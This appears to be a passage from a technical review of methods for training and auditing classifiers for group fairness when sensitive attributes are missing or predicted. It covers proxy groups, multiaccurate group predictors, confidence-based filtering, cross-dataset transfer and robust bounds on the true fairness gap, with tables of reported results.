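Training on the wrong groups has sometimes worked, which is surprising given these failures. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) took trained classifiers and added a constant to the scores of each stand-in group, choosing the constants to make the classifier fairer to those groups. They then measured fairness for the groups they cared about.

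Most of the tests used accurate coverage, which requires the share of each group that a classifier accepts to match the share with a positive outcome. Others compared each group's true positive rate with the overall rate. The table gives the average error on new data in percentage points.

| Measure and real groups | Stand-in groups | Before | After, stand-ins | After, real groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
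| Coverage, race (Adult) | Sex | 3.73 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| Coverage, sex (Adult) | Race | 2.82 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| True positive rate, race (Adult) | Sex | 8.66 | 8.53 | 4.71 |
| True positive rate, sex (Adult) | Race | 6.04 | 5.58 | 0.43 |
| Coverage, business size | Number of photos | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| Coverage, 16 regions | Chain or independent business | 4.49 | 4.14 | 2.57 |
| Coverage, 24 languages | 35 countries | 24.02 | 25.25 | 25.31 |

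Sex is a poor guide to race, yet adjusting for sex reduced the coverage error for race almost as much as adjusting for race itself. The choice of measure probably explains this. If a classifier accepts too few people in every group, correcting the total for men and women also corrects most of the error for each race. Raising everyone's acceptance rate does little to improve a measure that compares groups. Adjusting for sex barely improved the results for race on true positive rates, and adjusting for race barely improved them for sex. Demographic disparity also compares groups, so the coverage results are weak evidence that adjusting for unrelated groups would reduce it.

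The last row shows a different problem, which is that the adjustment fitted random variation in the many languages and countries with few examples. Adjusting by country cut the coverage error for languages from 12.05 to 0.28 on the training data but raised it on new data. Adjusting by language itself did no better, so the error came from small samples, not from using country as a stand-in.

Gupta and colleagues also analysed when training on stand-in groups should help. They compared the parameters that would make a model fair to the stand-in groups with those that would make it fair to the real ones. If the two sets overlap, and some simplifying conditions hold, training on the stand-ins never moves the model's parameters further from the overlap, though the fairness gap may not shrink at every step. If the sets do not overlap, training on the stand-ins can make both accuracy and fairness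 worse.

*Proxy Fairness* suggests that stand-ins may work better for less flexible models, and the covariance identity gives a reason. The paper's adjustment had a single number for each stand-in group, so it could not favour some members of a group over others. A neural network with hundreds of features can, and can therefore change the hidden gap while it closes the estimated one. The paper's experiments did not test models this flexible.

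## Training the group predictor for the use it will be put to

The weighted estimator can miss a gap only if the model's decisions are related to the group predictor's errors. One remedy is to train the predictor so that its errors are unrelated to those decisions, but developers usually train it to identify groups as accurately as possible. For example, *FairGU* (2026) fits a predictor to the members of a social network whose group is on record, then uses its guesses for everyone during fairness training. But a fairness penalty needs an accurate estimate of the gap, and the most accurate predictor doesn't always provide one.

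### Why accuracy is the wrong target

Suppose a bank has 200 applicants, 100 with long credit histories and 100 without. Group 1 makes up 30 of those with long histories and 60 of those without. A model that approves everyone with a long history accepts 30 of the 90 people in group 1 and 70 of the 110 in group 0, so the true gap in acceptance rates is about −30 percentage points.

One group predictor uses names. It labels 20 members of group 1, all with long histories, as group 0 and labels everyone else correctly. It is 90% accurate, but it identifies only 10 members of group 1 among the approved applicants and gives a gap of −55 points.

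Another predictor uses only credit history. It gives people with long histories a 0.3 probability of being in group 1 and everyone else 0.6. Labels based on these probabilities would be only 65% accurate. Yet the weighted estimator gives exactly the right gap, because the probabilities add up to 30 among the approved applicants and 90 overall.

In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi and Beutel (2021) found in experiments that a predictor with higher test accuracy does not always measure bias better. They also showed theoretically that the best predictor for measuring bias sometimes splits its errors as unevenly as possible between the groups. For example, suppose each group has 100 people and the predictor mislabels 40 people in total, all typical of their real group. Under the shrinkage rule of Lamy and colleagues, the estimated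 gap is 60% of the true gap if 20 of them come from each group, but 71% if all 40 come from group 1, even though overall accuracy is the same.

### Errors unrelated to any model's decisions

In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) proposed that an upstream party with people's group records train a group predictor. Downstream developers without these records then use the predictor to train their own models. The upstream party doesn't know which model a developer will end up with, but it knows the class of possible models, $\mathcal H$, such as all linear classifiers.

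For demographic disparity, the predictor has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-b(x))\,h(x)\big]=0\ \text{ for every } h\in\mathcal H,\qquad \mathbb{E}[b(x)]=\mathbb{E}[s]$$

where $h(x)$ is 1 if model $h$ approves a person with features $x$ and 0 otherwise. Whichever model the developer chooses, the predicted number of group 1 members among the people it approves must equal the real number. This is a form of multiaccuracy, which *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) defines as predictions that are approximately unbiased overall and within every group on a list. Here the "groups" on the list are the sets of people that each model would approve.

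The condition makes the estimated gap equal the true gap:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[b\,h]}{\mathbb{E}[b]}-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-b)\,h]}{\mathbb{E}[1-b]}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,h]}{\mathbb{E}[s]}-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-s)\,h]}{\mathbb{E}[1-s]}$$

The weighted estimate on the left side equals the true gap on the right because the condition lets us replace $b$ with $s$ in every numerator and denominator. This works for every model in $\mathcal H$, so the estimate stays correct at every training step as long as training stays within the class. In the covariance identity, the hidden gap is zero for all of these models. If the condition holds only approximately, so that each group's estimated acceptance rate is within $\alpha$ of the true rate, the estimated gap is off by at most $2\alpha$. A mixed loss compares average scores, so it requires the condition to hold with scores in place of $h(x)$.

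The exact probability of membership given all the features always satisfies this condition, but learning it can take an impractical amount of data. Multiaccuracy is easier to achieve because the errors only have to cancel out among the people each model approves. The predictor based on credit history does this for a model that uses only credit history, although it is wrong about many individuals.

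Diana and colleagues focused on equal error rates, which require a model to be wrong equally often in each group. An indicator that the prediction is wrong then replaces $h(x)$ in the condition. The upstream party therefore needs data on outcomes as well as groups, but developers may want to predict different outcomes, such as default and fraud. The upstream party can train on a sample of typical tasks, which gives a guarantee for most similar tasks, or it can specify a class of rules that might determine the outcomes and require the condition to hold for all of them.

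### A game between two programs

A class such as all linear classifiers contains far too many models to check one by one. Diana and colleagues therefore set up a game between a learner, which adjusts the group predictor, and an auditor, which looks for a model that exposes its errors. In the version for demographic disparity, each round has three steps:

1. The program computes the error $s_i-b_i$ for each person in the labelled data.
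2. The auditor searches $\mathcal H$ for the model with the largest violation, $\big|\sum_i(s_i-b_i)\,h(x_i)\big|$.
3. The learner changes the predictor to reduce this violation, while keeping the total predicted membership right and the squared errors small.

With the predictor based on names, the auditor might pick the model that approves everyone with a long history. The predictor predicts 10 members of group 1 among those people, but there are 30, so the violation is 20. The learner can remove this violation by raising the probabilities for those people by 0.2 on average. The auditor then looks for another model with a large violation.

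Diana and colleagues proved that the average of the learner's predictors over many rounds meets the condition to any chosen precision, on two assumptions. A suitable predictor must exist among those the learner can choose, and the auditor must be able to find the worst model. The second task is usually intractable, so in practice they approximated it with a linear regression. For equal error rates, the learner minimised

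$$0.1\sum_i(s_i-b_i)^2+\left|\frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i s_i}-1\right|+\Big|\sum_i(s_i-b_i)\,\mathbf 1[h_t(x_i)\ne y_i]\Big|$$

where $h_t$ is the auditor's model in round $t$. They ran 300 rounds.

### Results on New York survey data

They tested the method on six prediction tasks using American Community Survey records from New York State, with 39,828 to 196,104 people per task. The sensitive attributes were race (white or non-white), age (divided at 40) and sex. The group predictors and the downstream models were linear. For comparison, they also trained downstream models using people's real groups, the predictions of an ordinary linear regression, and group labels from a logistic regression.

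One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For age, using the multiaccurate predictor worked almost exactly as well as using the real groups, with a gap in error rates near zero and an overall error just under 29%. With the other two predictors, the gap stayed at or above about 1 percentage point. For race, the multiaccurate predictor gave gaps about 0.3 points larger than the real groups did, and errors about 1 point higher. For sex, its smallest gap was about 0.7 points larger than the smallest gap with the real groups.

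Results were worse on some other tasks. In predicting whether a commute took more than 20 minutes, training with real groups reduced the gap between men and women to nearly zero. The multiaccurate predictor left a gap of 1.6 points, the ordinary regression 1.2 and the labels 1.8. Diana and colleagues suggest that no linear predictor may have satisfied the condition there. They could see every such failure in the training data, so they recommend that the upstream party test the predictor before releasing it. The upstream party trains one model with the predictor and another with real groups, and discards the predictor if the results differ.

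Ordinary linear regression often did nearly as well as the multiaccurate predictor. One likely reason is that least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with every feature in the regression, and therefore with any weighted sum of those features. Linear regression thus satisfies the condition for linear scores, though not for the yes-or-no decisions made from them. The probabilities from an unpenalised logistic regression have the same property, but lose it when the developer turns them into labels. A developer with a linear model may therefore get much of the benefit by keeping the probabilities and fitting the group predictor to all the model's features.

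### Models outside the class

The guarantee does not cover models outside $\mathcal H$. Suppose the bank uses the predictor based on credit history, but its model also considers home ownership. The model approves 50 of the 100 people with long histories, including only 5 of the 30 who belong to group 1, and nobody else. The predictor assigns 15 of the 50 approvals to group 1, so the estimated gap is −15 points, while the true gap is −35 points.

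A developer who replaces a linear model with a neural network can run into the same problem. The upstream party could plan for this by having the auditor search a larger class, but the guarantee requires more labelled people as the class becomes more complex. If the class includes every possible model, only the exact membership probability satisfies the condition. Diana and colleagues say non-linear predictors and models need further experiments, because the good results on new data may be due to the simplicity of the linear ones.

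### Using only people whose group is clear

Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, used a standard kind of group predictor but applied fairness constraints only to people whose group it could predict with confidence. They reasoned that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose features do not reveal their group. This reasoning holds if the predictor has all the information that the model uses. Otherwise, the model may be able to distinguish groups that the predictor cannot.

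They trained a neural network, the student, on people with group records. A second network, the teacher, used a running average of the student's parameters. To measure uncertainty, they ran the teacher several times with randomly chosen units switched off, averaged the membership probabilities and calculated the entropy:

$$u=-b\ln b-(1-b)\ln(1-b)$$

This uncertainty is 0 when the group is certain and 0.69 when $b=0.5$. The student also learned to match the teacher's output for people with low uncertainty, including those without group records. Kenfack and colleagues then trained the classifier only on people below an uncertainty threshold. The best threshold on Adult was 0.30, which keeps people whose more likely group has a probability of at least 91%. On COMPAS the best threshold was 0.60, which lowers that minimum probability to about 71%. In another version, they kept everyone but gave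 people with more certain group predictions more weight in the fairness constraint.

They compared this with three simpler ways to fill in missing groups. Nearest-neighbour imputation copies the group of the most similar people whose group is recorded. A plain predictor labels everyone, however uncertain the prediction. Random replacement, from Jung and colleagues, keeps the confident predictions and draws the other labels at random, in proportion to how common each group is among people with the same features and outcome.

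The datasets were Adult, a newer version of Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and a set of law school records. In the main tests, 20% of people had a recorded group. The table gives each logistic regression's accuracy, followed by its absolute demographic disparity.

| Group information | Adult | COMPAS | CelebA | Law school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 85.1%, 0.171 | 68.1%, 0.285 | 80.3%, 0.176 | 79.3%, 0.014 |
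| Real groups | 82.9%, 0.005 | 63.4%, 0.032 | 78.2%, 0.008 | 79.6%, 0.004 |
| Plain predictor | 82.9%, 0.009 | 63.4%, 0.049 | 80.0%, 0.008 | 79.2%, 0.018 |
| Random replacement | 83.4%, 0.009 | 61.2%, 0.032 | 78.2%, 0.008 | 76.5%, 0.005 |
| Confident predictions only | 83.0%, 0.007 | 67.6%, 0.085 | 79.3%, 0.003 | 80.5%, 0.001 |
| Weighted by confidence | 84.6%, 0.032 | 67.2%, 0.027 | 79.9%, 0.038 | 80.6%, 0.008 |

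On Adult, keeping only confident predictions gave almost the same results as the plain predictor. On COMPAS, it raised accuracy by 4 points but widened the gap between groups. Weighting by confidence did much better on COMPAS, beating training with the real groups on both accuracy and fairness. Kenfack and colleagues think that applying fairness constraints to people whose group is uncertain lowers accuracy without making the model much fairer.

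In separate tests with random forests, nearest-neighbour imputation gave the worst trade-off between accuracy and fairness on Adult, COMPAS and the law school data. On CelebA, where it identified sex with 95% accuracy, it did about as well as using the real group labels.

Kenfack and colleagues also trained models on only the *uncertain* people, without any fairness constraint. In one test on Adult, this reduced the gap from 0.08 to 0.009 and accuracy from 82% to 77%. They take this as support for their reasoning. But about three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate and have no gap at all. The small gap may therefore mean only that the model rarely predicted a high income.

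Selecting people by confidence can also produce an unrepresentative sample, as it did with the Black applicants in Chen and colleagues' mortgage data. The finished model will still be used to make decisions about the people left out of training. Kenfack and colleagues found that under-represented groups can have higher average uncertainty, though some members of these groups remained in the sample even at strict thresholds. They advise developers to check that no group drops out.

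A developer can discard less data by removing uncertain people from the fairness penalty but keeping them in the prediction loss. *FairSplit* (2026) did this for people whose group records were missing. On a CelebA task, the gap was 52.8 points with ordinary training. With this method, it was 21.8 points when 10% of the records were missing and 28.0 when 30% were missing. The experiment removed records at random, but people with uncertain predictions are likely to differ from the rest.

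### Training the predictor and the classifier together

All these methods finish training the group predictor before the classifier uses it. Training both at once lets them share what they learn about the data, but it also allows the optimiser to reduce the penalty by changing people's predicted groups. Suppose the classifier approves 40 of 100 people in group 1 and 60 of 100 in group 0. If the predictor moves 10 approved people from group 0 to group 1 and 10 rejected people from group 1 to group 0, both predicted groups have an approval rate of 50%, so the estimated gap is zero even though no decision has changed.

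The gradient pushes the predictor in exactly this direction. If $\hat\mu(1)$ and $\hat\mu(0)$ are the groups' estimated average scores, the derivative of the weighted estimate with respect to person $j$'s membership probability is

$$\frac{\partial\hat\Delta}{\partial b_j}=\frac{f_j-\hat\mu(1)}{\sum_i b_i}+\frac{f_j-\hat\mu(0)}{\sum_i(1-b_i)}$$

When group 1 has the lower average, the penalty therefore moves people with high scores into group 1 and people with low scores out of it.

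In *Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prevent this with a stop-gradient, which treats the membership probabilities as constants when computing the penalty's gradient. The predictor still learns from the group records, but the penalty cannot change it. Their network also splits the information in the features into parts related and unrelated to the sensitive attribute, and predicts the group from the related part alone.

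They also replaced the classifier's predictions in the final penalty with those of an auxiliary classifier trained without fairness constraints. This change is harder to understand because the penalty, as written, does not depend on the main classifier and so cannot make it fairer. Yet the model was much less fair when they removed the penalty, so their code presumably differs from the published formula.

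Wang and colleagues' method had a smaller demographic disparity than six other methods on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA. On Adult, it had a disparity of 0.068 and an accuracy of 84.1%, while the next best disparity was 0.084. But at least 60% of each group's records were available in every test, and most of the competing methods use no group records. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with a plain group predictor.

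The predictor was weak. In the easier of two tests on Adult, it recovered 67.5% of the missing records. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, and the test hid men's records twice as often as women's, so always guessing "man" would have been right about 80% of the time. The stop-gradient is a sensible precaution, but these results do not show that joint training produces good estimates of group membership.

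### When the group records come from another population

A bank with no group records of its own may have to use someone else's. *Fairness without Demographics through Shared Latent Space-Based Debiasing* (Islam, Chen and Cai, 2024) presents a method for this that works even if the two datasets contain different people, features and outcomes. Two networks convert the source data, which has group records, and the target data, which does not, into a shared representation. To link the datasets, the method matches people with favourable outcomes in one to those with favourable outcomes in the other, and does the same for unfavourable outcomes. It then learns to predict groups from the source representations.

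Next, the method adapts the predictor to the target data. It treats the more confident half of the predictions as correct labels, and trains the predictor to keep the other half stable when the method adds noise to those people's representations. Finally, the method trains the classifier against an adversary, a network that tries to guess each person's predicted group from the classifier's output.

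Islam and colleagues chose an adversary because explicit fairness penalties and constraints worked poorly with their predicted groups. They suspect that the fairness measures were too sensitive to mistakes in the group predictions. Anyone who uses a mixed loss with a predictor from another dataset may have the same problem.

The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each outcome) and then demographic disparity. ACSIncome is a newer income dataset, and Default contains credit card customers. The last column shows the results after adding real group records for 1% of the target training data.

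| Source → target | Ordinary training | Source records only | Plus 1% of target records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome → Adult | 77.3%, 0.164 | 70.0%, 0.078 | 76.3%, 0.103 |
| Adult → ACSIncome | 79.8%, 0.123 | 72.3%, 0.096 | 79.7%, 0.083 |
| Adult → Default | 78.1%, 0.114 | 75.2%, 0.084 | 77.5%, 0.080 |
| Adult → COMPAS | 68.4%, 0.235 | 67.6%, 0.221 | 65.3%, 0.224 |

Moving between the two income datasets reduced the gap but lowered accuracy by more than 7 points. Records for 1% of the target data, a few hundred people for Adult, restored most of the lost accuracy. Moving from income data to criminal justice data barely reduced the gap. Islam and colleagues think this is because the two domains are so different that their data are hard to align.

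Transfer works better when the same features reveal the group across datasets. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that predictors trained on two collections of chest X-rays could also identify patients' sex in two other collections. Given a random man and a random woman, they ranked the two correctly at least 95% of the time. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) trained a gender predictor on artificial sentences or generated descriptions of people, then used it to make a classifier of real biographies fairer. On average, accuracy and fairness fell very little.

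A multiaccurate predictor can fail in a new population even if the relationship between features and groups stays the same. Suppose that group 1 makes up 20% of city residents with long credit histories and 40% of rural ones. If the upstream data has equal numbers of each, predicting a probability of 0.3 for everyone with a long history is right on average. But if 90% of a bank's applicants with long histories are rural, group 1 makes up 38% of those applicants. For the model that approves everyone with a long history, the estimated gap is still −30 points, but the true gap is −22 if nothing else has changed. The exact probability given both history and residence would still be right.

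If the relationship itself changes, even exact probabilities from the source data are wrong. *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation* (2022), another method for transferring group information, leaves such changes to future work. Quantifiers can correct for some changes in group shares, but none of the methods in this section does so.

Diana and colleagues warn that their results depend on the upstream and downstream data coming from the same distribution, and that developers may not notice when this stops being true. Their test before release cannot detect such a change, because it uses only the upstream party's data. A bank would need group records for at least a sample of its own applicants to detect it.

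## Training against bounds and worst cases

A bank that cannot trust its estimate of the gap may still know roughly how many mistakes its group predictor makes. It can then work out how large the true gap could be, and train its model to keep that worst case small. The true gap is usually smaller than the worst case, so this approach tends to reduce accuracy more than training on a single estimate does.

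### How far real groups can differ from guessed ones

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, asked how unfair a model can be to the real groups when it is fair to the guessed ones. Let $p_j$ be the distribution of features and outcomes in real group $j$, and $\hat p_j$ the distribution in the guessed group. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set $A$ of possible people:

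$$\mathrm{TV}(p_j,\hat p_j)=\max_A\big|p_j(A)-\hat p_j(A)\big|$$

The people whom a model approves form one such set. The acceptance rate of the real group therefore cannot differ from that of the guessed group by more than this distance. Let $g_j(\theta)$ be the amount by which a model breaks its fairness limit for real group $j$, and $\hat g_j(\theta)$ the same amount for the guessed group. The theorem is then

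$$\hat g_j(\theta)\le 0\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{TV}(p_j,\hat p_j)\le\gamma_j\quad\Rightarrow\quad g_j(\theta)\le\gamma_j$$

For true positive rates, the bank has to measure the distance among people who would repay.

The bank cannot calculate the distance without real group records, but it can often find an upper limit. If the real and guessed groups are the same size, the distance is at most the fraction of the real group that the predictor mislabels. The bank can estimate this fraction from an auxiliary set of real and guessed groups, without features or outcomes.

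In the earlier example with two neighbourhoods, labelling people by address mislabelled 20% of each group. Both guessed groups had an acceptance rate of 50%, so the true rates must lie between 30% and 70%, and the true gap could be as large as 40 points. One way of distributing the approvals gave rates of 30% and 70%, so the bound cannot be tighter without more information.

The condition about size matters because a predictor that flags all 100 members of group 1 and 100 other people mislabels no member of group 1, yet half of the people it flags do not belong to the group. When the sizes differ, a safe value for $\gamma_j$ is the larger of two fractions: the share of real members whom the predictor misses, and the share of flagged people who do not belong. The race labels that Elzayn and colleagues used in Florida missed two thirds of Black voters, so the theorem allows the real acceptance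 rate to differ from the guessed one by up to 67 percentage points.

### Searching for the worst case

The theorem alone does not change training, because adding a constant to the estimated gap leaves its gradient as it was. To guarantee fairness for the real groups, Wang and colleagues require a model to be fair to every group that the real one could be:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\tilde p_j:\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde p_j,\hat p_j)\le\gamma_j}g_j(\theta,\tilde p_j)\le 0\ \text{ for every } j$$

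This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, training for the worst distribution within a given distance. In practice, $\tilde p_j$ is a list of weights on the people in the training set. At the start, the members of the guessed group share the weight equally and everyone else has none. The program may then move up to $\gamma_j$ of the total weight between any people, for example from approved members to rejected ones. In each round, it takes one step to reduce the model's loss, one to raise the multipliers on violated constraints, and one to shift the weights towards a larger violation.

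Their other method uses more detailed information, namely the probability that a person in guessed group $k$ belongs to real group $j$. It divides each guessed group into four cells according to outcome $y$ and decision $a$. The unknown $w(j\mid a,y,k)$ is the share of a cell that belongs to real group $j$. These shares, called soft assignments, must lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1 across the real groups, and agree with the auxiliary set:

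$$\sum_{a,y}w(j\mid a,y,k)\,\Pr(a,y\mid\hat s=k)=\Pr(s=j\mid\hat s=k)$$

Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou had proposed these conditions for audits. For a fixed model, finding the assignment with the largest violation is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The sizes of the cells change with the model's decisions, so the training algorithm has to solve the linear program again at every iteration. It then holds the assignment fixed while it takes one gradient step on the model and one on the multipliers.

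Soft assignments can rule out cases that the total variation distance allows. Suppose a model approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second. Group 1 makes up 80% of the first and 20% of the second, so the model approves exactly 80 of the group's 100 members, whichever residents they are. The total variation method allows any approval rate from 80% to 100%. But if the model approves half of each neighbourhood, both methods allow the same range, from 30% to 70%.

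The real and guessed groups can even be based on different attributes. For example, a bank could use people's country of residence to guess the language they speak at home, as long as it knows how the two are related.

Wang and colleagues proved that an ideal version of the soft-assignment method converges to a nearly optimal model that nearly meets the constraints. That version solves a difficult non-convex problem in every round and returns a random mixture of models. The practical version described above has no such proof.

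An exact worst case can be too strict to be useful. Suppose no group's acceptance rate may be more than 5 points below the overall rate, and $\gamma_j$ is 10% for every group. At least one guessed group has a rate no higher than the overall rate, and the worst case lowers that group's rate by up to another 10 points, so only a model that approves everyone, or at most 5% of people, can pass.

### Results with 10% to 50% of groups wrong

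Wang and colleagues tested both methods with linear classifiers on Adult and CreditCard. On Adult, the groups were three categories of race, and no group's true positive rate could be more than 5 points below the overall rate. On CreditCard, the groups were three levels of education. The limit there was 3 points, and no group's false positive rate could be more than 3 points above the overall false positive rate. They moved a random 10% to 50% of people into the wrong group.

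Training on the guessed groups without any correction gave an error rate close to that of training on the real groups, however many labels were wrong. The models still met the constraints for the guessed groups, but they violated them more for the real groups as the share of wrong labels grew.

The table gives the robust methods' error rate, followed by the largest violation for a real group in percentage points. A negative violation means the model met the constraint with room to spare.

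| Groups wrong | Adult, total variation | Adult, soft assignments | CreditCard, total variation | CreditCard, soft assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2%, +0.2 | 14.8%, −4.8 | 20.6%, −0.6 | 18.2%, 0.0 |
| 20% | 20.0%, −4.5 | 15.7%, −4.8 | 20.9%, −0.8 | 18.2%, +0.4 |
| 30% | 21.6%, −4.4 | 15.8%, +0.2 | 21.2%, −0.6 | 19.8%, −2.5 |
| 40% | 20.9%, −1.9 | 18.8%, −1.6 | 21.0%, −1.7 | 21.3%, −2.8 |
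| 50% | 21.9%, −3.0 | 21.8%, +0.4 | 21.1%, −1.5 | 21.1%, −1.4 |

Averaged over ten random splits of the data, both methods met the constraints or came within half a point of doing so. The standard errors were as large as 3 points. Where they were that large, results varied by about 10 points from split to split, so a single model could violate a constraint by a wide margin.

The robust methods greatly reduced accuracy when many group labels were wrong. Without constraints, the error was 14.5% on Adult and 18.0% on CreditCard, and training with the real groups raised it by at most 0.1 points. With half the group labels wrong, the robust models were only slightly better than predicting a low income for everyone in Adult, which gives an error of about 24%, or predicting that nobody in CreditCard will default, which gives about 22%. The unconstrained models had exceeded the limits by only 2.3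 and 2.6 points, so removing these small violations eliminated most of the models' predictive value.

Even these models were more accurate than the exact worst case permits. With a tolerance of 5 points and at least 10% of group labels wrong, the total variation method should accept only models that identify at most 5% of high earners, or all of them. The first kind would have an error of about 23% on Adult, but every reported error was lower. The theoretical guarantee therefore does not cover the tested models. The gradient search may have stopped short of the true worst case, and the researchers also allowed some extra slack during training.

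The tests were also easier than the problem the methods address. They used random mislabelling, which is unrelated to the model's decisions, so a simple correction with known error rates would have worked. The results do not show how the methods perform when labelling mistakes and decisions are related, as in the two neighbourhoods.

### Two estimates on either side of the true gap

A small number of real group records can rule out much of the worst case. Elzayn and colleagues used such records to check whether the true gap lies between two estimates. One is the weighted estimate, $\hat\Delta$. The other is the linear estimate, which is the slope of the line that best predicts the model's decisions from the membership probability $b$:

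$$\hat\Delta_L=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

It equals the weighted estimate divided by $R$, the measure of how informative the predictor is. Since $R$ is at most 1, the linear estimate is never closer to zero than the weighted one. In large samples, if $b$ is calibrated,

$$\hat\Delta_L=\Delta+\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Cov}(f,b\mid s)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

This covariance is positive if, among people of the same real group, those with a higher $b$ tend to get better decisions. The error of the weighted estimate depends on a different covariance, $\mathbb E[\mathrm{Cov}(f,s\mid b)]$, which is positive if real members of group 1 get better decisions than other people with the same $b$. If both covariances are positive, then

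$$\hat\Delta\le\Delta\le\hat\Delta_L$$

If both are negative, the order is reversed. If they have opposite signs, the true gap lies outside the range.

An earlier example followed a model in the two neighbourhoods as training reduced its weighted estimate from −24 points to zero:

| | Weighted estimate | True gap | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −24 | −44 | −67 |
| After training | 0 | −20 | 0 |

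Before training, both covariances are negative, because group 1 does worse than group 0 within each neighbourhood and members of either group do worse if they live in the first neighbourhood, where $b$ is higher. The true gap is therefore between the two estimates. After training, members of both groups do better if they live in the first neighbourhood, so one covariance is now positive while the other is still negative. The true gap is not zero, even though both estimates are.

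### Enforcing the signs during training

Elzayn and colleagues prevent this by making the signs part of the training problem. To keep the true gap between 0 and $\alpha$, they minimise the prediction loss under three constraints:

$$\hat\Delta_L\le\alpha,\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{Cov}(f,b\mid s)]\ge0,\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{Cov}(f,s\mid b)]\ge0$$

The linear estimate needs only $b$, so they calculate it on the whole training set. The covariances require real groups, so they calculate those on the labelled subset. Each constraint has its own multiplier:

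$$\text{prediction loss}+\mu_1\big(\hat\Delta_L-\alpha\big)-\mu_2\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{Cov}(f,b\mid s)]-\mu_3\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{Cov}(f,s\mid b)]$$

They then solve the same problem with the signs reversed, so both covariances must be negative and the linear estimate must be at least $-\alpha$. They keep whichever of the two models has the lower loss.

The condition on $\mathrm{Cov}(f,b\mid s)$ makes the linear estimate an upper limit, but alone it would allow a true gap far below $-\alpha$. The other condition rules this out by making the weighted estimate a lower limit. The weighted estimate is $R$ times the linear one, so it can be the smaller only if neither is negative. The true gap must then lie between 0 and $\alpha$.

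Even with unlimited data, the method rejects fair models whose covariances have opposite signs. But the developer can use the labelled people to check how the predictor's mistakes relate to the model's decisions, rather than having to assume the relationship.

### Tests on voter records

Elzayn and colleagues first tested the two estimates in an audit. They trained models to predict 2016 voter turnout in six southern US states, then audited each model on 150,000 voters, 1,500 of whom had a recorded race. The range between the estimates contained the true gap every time, after allowing for sampling error.

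The bounds of Kallus and colleagues also contained it, but were on average 3.8 times as wide. They ran from about −50 to 50 points, so they could not show which group had the advantage. Those bounds allow any relationship between race and decisions that fits the separate data on each, while Elzayn and colleagues used the labelled voters to narrow the possibilities.

For the training test, they used 150,000 Florida voters, with 80% for training and 1% labelled by race. They trained logistic regressions to limit the gap in demographic disparity, true positive rates or false positive rates to 4, 6, 8 or 10 points. This gives 12 settings. The alternatives were:

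- **Labelled people only:** They trained an ordinary constrained model on the 1,500 labelled voters.
- **Soft assignments:** They used the code of Wang and colleagues, which did not cover demographic disparity and so applied to only eight settings.
- **Constraint on labelled people:** They adapted a method by Mozannar and colleagues, which calculates the prediction loss on everyone but the fairness constraint only on people with a recorded group.

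The method of Elzayn and colleagues kept the average gap over ten trials within the limit on new data in all 12 settings. Training with soft assignments did so in one setting, and neither training on labelled people alone nor the method of Mozannar and colleagues did so in any. The comparison with Mozannar and colleagues is somewhat uncertain because they had only sketched this use of their method, so Elzayn and colleagues had to write the adaptation themselves and guess how strictly to set its constraint.

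For true positive rates, their method was both more accurate and fairer than soft assignments and the method of Mozannar and colleagues. For false positive rates, it was less accurate than the alternatives but reduced the gap much further. Its accuracy was usually within 2 points of that of a model trained with everyone's real race, but the loss was larger under the strictest limits on demographic disparity and on gaps in true positive rates. Even small losses mattered, because the unconstrained model was right only about 67% of the time, and predicting that every voter turned out would have been right 57% of the time.

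Small neural networks met the limits less often, but their gaps were still smaller than those of the alternatives without full race records. On COMPAS, with 10% of 6,128 people labelled, the method met the limits in all 12 settings. Training on the labelled people alone met them in three, as did the method of Mozannar and colleagues. Soft assignments met every limit they could be applied to, but lost a lot of accuracy when the limit was on false positive rates.

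### Limits of the guarantee

Elzayn and colleagues proved that their training procedure nearly meets the constraints on average over all the models it produces during training. The guarantee applies if the developer picks one of those models at random. If half of the models had a gap of 10 points and the other half had a gap of −10, a bank that drew a new model for each applicant would have no gap overall, but a bank that kept one model would have a 10-point gap in one direction or the other.

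In their experiments, Elzayn and colleagues kept the model with the lowest training loss among those that met the constraints. The signs were right on the labelled people in 81% of cases, and the linear estimate was within the limit on the training data in 75%. The estimates bounded the true gap on new data in 97% of cases. The method therefore worked more often than its conditions held, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee the same result on other datasets.

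The labelled subset also limits what the bank can verify. About 14% of Florida's voters are Black, so 1,500 labelled people include about 210 Black voters. If half of each group gets a favourable decision, a gap measured directly on such a sample has a standard error of about 3.7 points, almost as large as the strictest limit. The covariance estimates depend on the same small sample.

The two estimates also fail if $b$ is badly calibrated. In the earlier example with three neighbourhoods, both estimates are zero and neither covariance is negative, so the model would pass despite its true gap of about −8 points. The bank therefore also has to check the calibration of $b$ on the labelled data.

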